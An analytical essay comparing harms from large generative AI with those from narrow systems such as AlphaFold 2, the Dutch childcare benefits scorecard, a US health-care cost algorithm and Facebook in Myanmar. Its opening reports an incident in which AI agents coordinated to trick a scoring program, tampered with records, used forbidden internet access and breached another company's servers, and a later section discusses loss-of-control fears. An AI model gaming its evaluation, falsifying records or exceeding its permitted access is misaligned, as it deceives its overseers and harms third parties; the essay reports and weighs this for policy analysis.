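METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, carried out the independent investigation. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. According to noze's account of the report, the agents' main motive was to understand how the scoring program worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped investigate the attack for Hugging Face, likewise told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt describes days of coordinated attempts to trick the scoring program, including attempts to tamper with records.

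OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and regards it as a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. People at the company also failed to act on several warnings, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. One OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May.

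Fortune reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to limit their outside investigation to 7 to 13 July, although the first message between agents dates from 12 May. The setting was also unusual, because OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software and had reduced their safeguards. An agent given an ordinary task, such as booking train tickets, is much less likely to gain access to another company's servers.

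The known damage was modest, but the incident is a documented case of a kind of accident that had been largely theoretical. The agents had tools that let them act, and most of those behind the attack ran on the same model, so a tendency to cheat could appear in hundreds of them at once. If AlphaFold 2 failed hundreds of times at once, it would produce hundreds of wrong protein structures, which could hurt someone only if people relied on them.

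### Copied works, personal data and low-paid labour

Some harm happens before anyone uses a model. Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright, and rarely ask the authors for permission.

In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge in the same court decided a similar case in Meta's favour, because the authors who sued had not shown that its models harmed the market for their work. He added that other authors might win with better evidence. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised German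 song lyrics and could reproduce them.

The copying is well documented, but courts disagree about when it is illegal. Estimates of how much income authors will lose to text from language models are mostly forecasts.

AlphaFold 2 poses no real copyright problem because its training data was public, but other narrow systems can infringe copyright. In February 2025, a US judge ruled that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by copying another firm's summaries of court cases to build a legal search tool that was neither general nor generative.

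The training text also contains personal data, and users type in more. In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT showed some people the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI said the fault might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT later that month and allowed it back in April, after OpenAI made changes. AlphaFold 2 poses much less privacy risk, since a protein sequence from a public database normally doesn't identify anyone.

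Developers also need people to label examples of harmful text, so that a model can learn to avoid it. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya, employed through a contractor, had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI for take-home pay of between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The four workers Time interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. This case doesn't show what conditions are like across the industry. For AlphaFold 2, the equivalent work was done by professional scientists, whose laboratory research produced the protein structures it was trained on.

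### False answers and vulnerable users

A false answer can do harm even if nobody intends it. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a document that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. Li and colleagues found other incidents in which hallucinations reached a court, and they partly blame users for not checking the answers.

AlphaFold 2 has a similar problem, because it sometimes gives a wrong structure a high confidence score, and a biologist may lose months of work. But a drug based on that structure has to pass laboratory tests and clinical trials before doctors can prescribe it, whereas a person can act on a chatbot's medical advice within minutes.

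OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was around 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT harms, and some may find it helpful.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, while the company denies responsibility for his death. Such cases show that vulnerable people rely on chatbots, sometimes for months, but the cause of a particular death is much harder to establish. Incident databases are also likely to miss slower harms, such as isolation or dependence, because these don't happen on a single date. AlphaFold 2 is unlikely to cause harms of this kind because biologists don't confide in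 it, although they may rely on it too heavily.

### The disputed catastrophic risks

Developers and governments also take much more severe risks seriously. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. AISI reports that the best models have far surpassed PhD-level experts at answering its biology questions. The British government has put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more.

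Sceptics reply that the danger is unproven. "Could not rule out" is a much weaker claim than "found", and a model can pass a written test without being able to teach someone laboratory work, where even moving small amounts of liquid accurately takes practice. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions have been available for decades and that the hard part is practical skill, which biologists learn through years of failed experiments and from more experienced colleagues.

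Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, disagree. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic laboratory skills. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, hardly anyone completed the core tasks, which supports Olvera, but five people did so in eight weeks without training or a chatbot, which supports Jia, Bostock and Mak.

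The other main fear is that people could lose control of AI systems. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A sceptic can answer that the agents were cheating on a test, in an environment with weak barriers, and that OpenAI stopped them once it noticed. A lasting loss of human control would take several more steps, which nobody has observed. Jernite's point that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate the threat from their models applies here too, although a company whose agents have just attacked another firm also has reasons to play down the attack.

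The expected-harm formula can't settle this argument because a catastrophe would be so severe that its term in the sum depends almost entirely on its probability, and there are no past cases from which to estimate that probability. Two careful people could choose probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand. Their totals for hyperscaled generative AI might then differ by a factor of more than 364, the ratio of ChatGPT's users to AlphaFold's.

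## Small and narrow systems that have done serious damage

Small, narrow systems can contribute to serious harm, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows. From 2013 to 2019, the tax office used a scoring model with a few dozen inputs to choose which claims its staff should check, while it was wrongly treating many thousands of parents as fraudsters. AlphaFold 2, which is also small and narrow, has done little known harm, yet with 93 million adjustable numbers it would be nearly 200,000 times as large as the scoring model even if that model had 500.

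### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and takes back any excess later. The Dutch finance ministry told parliament that the model was meant to catch errors before an overpayment grew into a large debt (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

Each month, the model gave every pending claim a risk score from 0 to 1. Staff had trained it on thousands of claims they had already judged correct or incorrect. From these, it had learned how much weight to give facts such as income, number of children and the distance between home and nursery. The average score was 0.05. Staff checked the riskiest claims by hand, without knowing the score or the reason for it.

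The model also raised an applicant's score if they were not a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this unlawful and discriminatory in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The tax office had removed the citizenship question from the childcare model in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped predict errors.

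Single parents, people without Dutch citizenship and families with incomes under €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare claims. The Dutch Ministry of Finance attributes this partly to low earners receiving the largest benefits, but does not rule out bias. The training method may also have contributed. Staff kept training the model on claims it had selected, along with some random ones, so it learned most about the kinds of family it already flagged.

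A high score delayed payment, sometimes for months, and could lead to a demand for documents. If a parent didn't send them, or the tax office lost them, staff could wrongly cut the benefit. The law, and the way the tax office applied it, then turned small errors into large debts.

The Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) criticises an all-or-nothing approach to these errors. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove the last €500 of costs might have to repay the full amount. Staff refused a repayment plan to parents they decided had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. They also took action against whole groups at once, accepting the risk of penalising honest parents. The government had earlier rejected advice to put a hardship clause in the law because it wanted the benefits office to run like a machine. The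 administrative courts upheld the harsh practice until October 2019.

That inquiry's terms of reference left out risk profiles and blacklists, so its focus on laws and institutions does not rule out the model as a cause of harm. According to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, a second inquiry that did look at data concluded that the use of data against fraud had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment, and it blamed all three branches of government.

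By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each is entitled to at least €30,000. The total paid by then was over €1.7 billion, according to government answers published by the upper house (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

The model probably didn't select most of these parents. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that staff received the 100 highest-scoring claims each month, which would be 8,000 claims over about 80 months. Even if each claim came from a different victim, that would cover less than a fifth of the victims. The model may have selected more claims, because staff were in principle supposed to check every claim that scored above 0.8.

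The tax office also discriminated without using the model. In two investigations into organised fraud, staff requested the details of all applicants of a particular nationality. The office separately kept a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, as DutchNews.nl (2022) reported when the data protection authority fined the ministry €3.7 million. The authority had already imposed fines of €2.75 million over nationality data, in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

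### An algorithm that ranked patients by cost

Much of the damage in the Netherlands came after the model had made its selection, but in a case from American health care, the main fault was in what the developer had trained the model to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that helped a hospital choose patients for extra care. The program used insurance records to predict how much each patient would cost, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need.

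Cost is a poor measure of need when some ill people get less treatment. If two patients have the same diabetes and kidney disease, but one lives far from a clinic and sees a doctor half as often, that patient costs less and gets a lower score. In the study, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The program didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Even so, at the score that automatically qualified patients for extra care, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

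Obermeyer and colleagues had data on about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients. They calculated that removing the gap in illness would raise the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They did not measure how many people became sicker because they missed out. Industry estimates suggest that programs of this kind cover about 200 million Americans a year, but the study examined only one program.

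The developer then tested a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Changing the prediction target in this way reduced the bias by 84%, and the model's size was irrelevant to the fix.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook's recommender system ranks the posts people see by predicting how likely each user is to click, comment or share, which is a narrow task. In Myanmar, where Facebook had close to 20 million users in 2018, military officers and Buddhist nationalists used the platform to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. From August 2017, the army killed thousands of Rohingya, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh.

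The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate, and called the company's response "slow and ineffective". Reuters found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. In August 2018, Facebook removed accounts and pages with almost 12 million followers, including the army commander-in-chief's. A few months later, it accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

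There is less evidence about the ranking algorithm itself, and nobody has established how much it contributed to the violence. The UN mission didn't measure how much the algorithm increased people's exposure to hate speech. It called for an independent investigation of how far posts had led to violence, and regretted that Facebook could not provide data for individual countries. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified the hatred, relying partly on leaked company documents that were not specific to Myanmar. Amnesty's claim is plausible, since posts that make people angry attract comments. But the army planned and carried out the killings, and Facebook's managers chose to operate in the country with hardly any moderators who could read the language.

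This system may not have been small. Facebook has not published the size of its 2017 models, but in 2021 its engineers described training recommenders with up to 12 trillion parameters, almost 70 times as many as GPT-3. Most of those parameters are entries in lookup tables, so the models need far less computation than you would expect from the count. The case is therefore better evidence that narrow systems can be dangerous than that small systems can be.

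### What the three cases have in common

| System | Kind of model | What it decided | People affected | Main causes of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits model | Scorecard with a few dozen inputs | Which claims staff checked | 43,753 recognised victims of the whole scandal; the model selected an unknown share | Harsh rules, suspicion of fraud, weak legal protection, a discriminatory input |
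| US health-care program | Prediction of cost from insurance records | Who automatically qualified for extra care | About 50,000 patients studied; similar programs cover about 200 million | Cost used as a stand-in for need |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Ranking by predicted engagement | Which posts people saw first | Close to 20 million users; more than 700,000 refugees | A military campaign, little moderation and, to an unknown extent, the ranking |

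Each of these systems influenced decisions about many people who had not chosen it and could not easily challenge it. Dutch parents couldn't find out why the model had selected them, and the official handling their claim didn't know either. The Rohingya had no say in what Facebook showed their neighbours.

A working appeals process can matter more than the model's design. Suppose a model scores 500,000 people and wrongly flags 1% of them, or 5,000 people. If officials correct nine out of ten of these errors within a week, 500 people are left with a lasting problem. If officials and courts trust the flag, the same model leaves all 5,000 with a lasting problem.

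AlphaFold 2 has no authority over anybody, and scientists can test its predictions before acting on them. But if a health ministry refused to pay for any drug whose target protein had an AlphaFold 2 confidence score below 80, it could deny treatment to thousands of patients.

Models much smaller than AlphaFold 2 are also common. Varoquaux and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the most used kinds of machine learning are linear models, which add up weighted inputs, and models built from decision trees. Banks, insurers and public agencies use such models to assess credit, prices and fraud. Most of these models probably do no serious harm, but not because they are small.

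### Biological design tools

Some chemistry and biology models are hazardous because they can propose harmful designs, even though they have no authority over people. Of the dangerous models, these are the most similar to AlphaFold 2, and some are small. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company, reported that their software had proposed 40,000 molecules with high predicted toxicity in under six hours, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules, and a molecule predicted to be toxic may be harmless or very hard to make.

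The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, assessed 57 tools and put 13 in its highest-concern group. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so their developers cannot control who uses them.

Turning a design into a weapon takes much more work. The US National Academies (2025) concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that existing tools could design relatively simple things such as toxins but not a new virus from scratch, and that making and testing a design in a laboratory was still a bottleneck.

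Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1, to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. This result weakens the academies' conclusion about design, although the team started from a small and very well-studied natural virus. It also supports the academies' point about laboratory work, because experienced scientists had to build and test hundreds of candidates, most of which failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of independent experts, also describes the added risk as uncertain because of the practical barriers to producing a weapon.

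Another barrier is that many companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that some screening software missed AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

No publicly known attack has used a design from one of these tools. The evidence is therefore of possible harm, unlike in the Dutch case, where harm has already happened. It is still enough to show that a model is not safe merely because it covers only biology.

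### Hooker's argument against compute thresholds

The Dutch and American cases suggest that training compute is a poor guide to harm across machine learning as a whole. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that this is true even among language models. Small models now often outperform much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many parameters, and Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B. Hooker attributes this to better training methods and cleaner data, which improve performance without requiring more compute.

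These comparisons count parameters, so they are weaker evidence against using compute as a measure than they seem. Falcon 180B has over 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion. The formula 6*ND* gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama, only about a fivefold difference. The smaller models are also newer, so the examples show that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but they don't show that compute is uninformative about models of the same generation. Hooker also led the research lab at Cohere, which made Aya 23 and benefits if people take smaller models seriously.

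Hooker's other objections are harder to answer. Researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, and lawmakers never justified setting the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP rather than elsewhere. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these problems appear far below either threshold. Developers can also arrange their training to stay under the limit if the rules don't specify exactly what compute to count. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts to each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

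Training compute also excludes the computing a model does after training. Two months after the essay appeared, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Running a model repeatedly on the same problem also helps. A model that solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If a program can check the answers, the user gets a much more capable system with the same training compute.

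*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and fine-tuning as further ways around a threshold. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A small distilled model can stay below every threshold now in force for general-purpose models.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of thresholds accept much of this criticism. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" because compute only roughly predicts what a model can do, which in turn only roughly predicts the harm it will cause. The paper argues that regulators should not base high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

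Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute is useful for deciding which models to examine. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using it alongside other tools, including tests of what a model can do. A developer can easily estimate compute before training starts, but can test capabilities only once a model exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also describes thresholds as a way to pre-select models for evaluation and reporting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well, and that asking developers to register large models has little downside.

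This is a good reply for general-purpose models. A false alarm means some paperwork and testing for a developer. The filter will miss distilled models, but the cyber abilities that AISI measured appeared in the leading closed models 4 to 7 months before open-weight models matched them. Testing the largest models first therefore gives regulators some warning of what smaller ones may soon be able to do, provided they act on the results.

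The reply doesn't help with the Dutch model. A compute threshold low enough to cover that scorecard would also cover many spreadsheets. Rules based on use, like the EU's for high-risk systems, suit such cases better because they depend on what a system decides and about whom. Biological design tools need a third approach, based on what they can design.

### How far the claim extends

The claim that AlphaFold 2 and the largest generative models differ by orders of magnitude can hold if the measure is specified. Training compute differs by a factor of more than 10,000, training electricity by a factor of roughly 1,000 or more, and the number of users by a factor of several hundred.

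The claim would be false if it covered all other machine learning instead of just AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 is not representative of small models, because it gives scientists predictions they can check, while many smaller models help decide who gets money or medical care. The Dutch scorecard needed far less computation than AlphaFold 2, yet the Dutch government has paid over €1.7 billion to victims of the scandal to which the scorecard contributed, more than the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books. Payouts depend on law and politics as well as on harm, and the scorecard was responsible for only part of the Dutch total.
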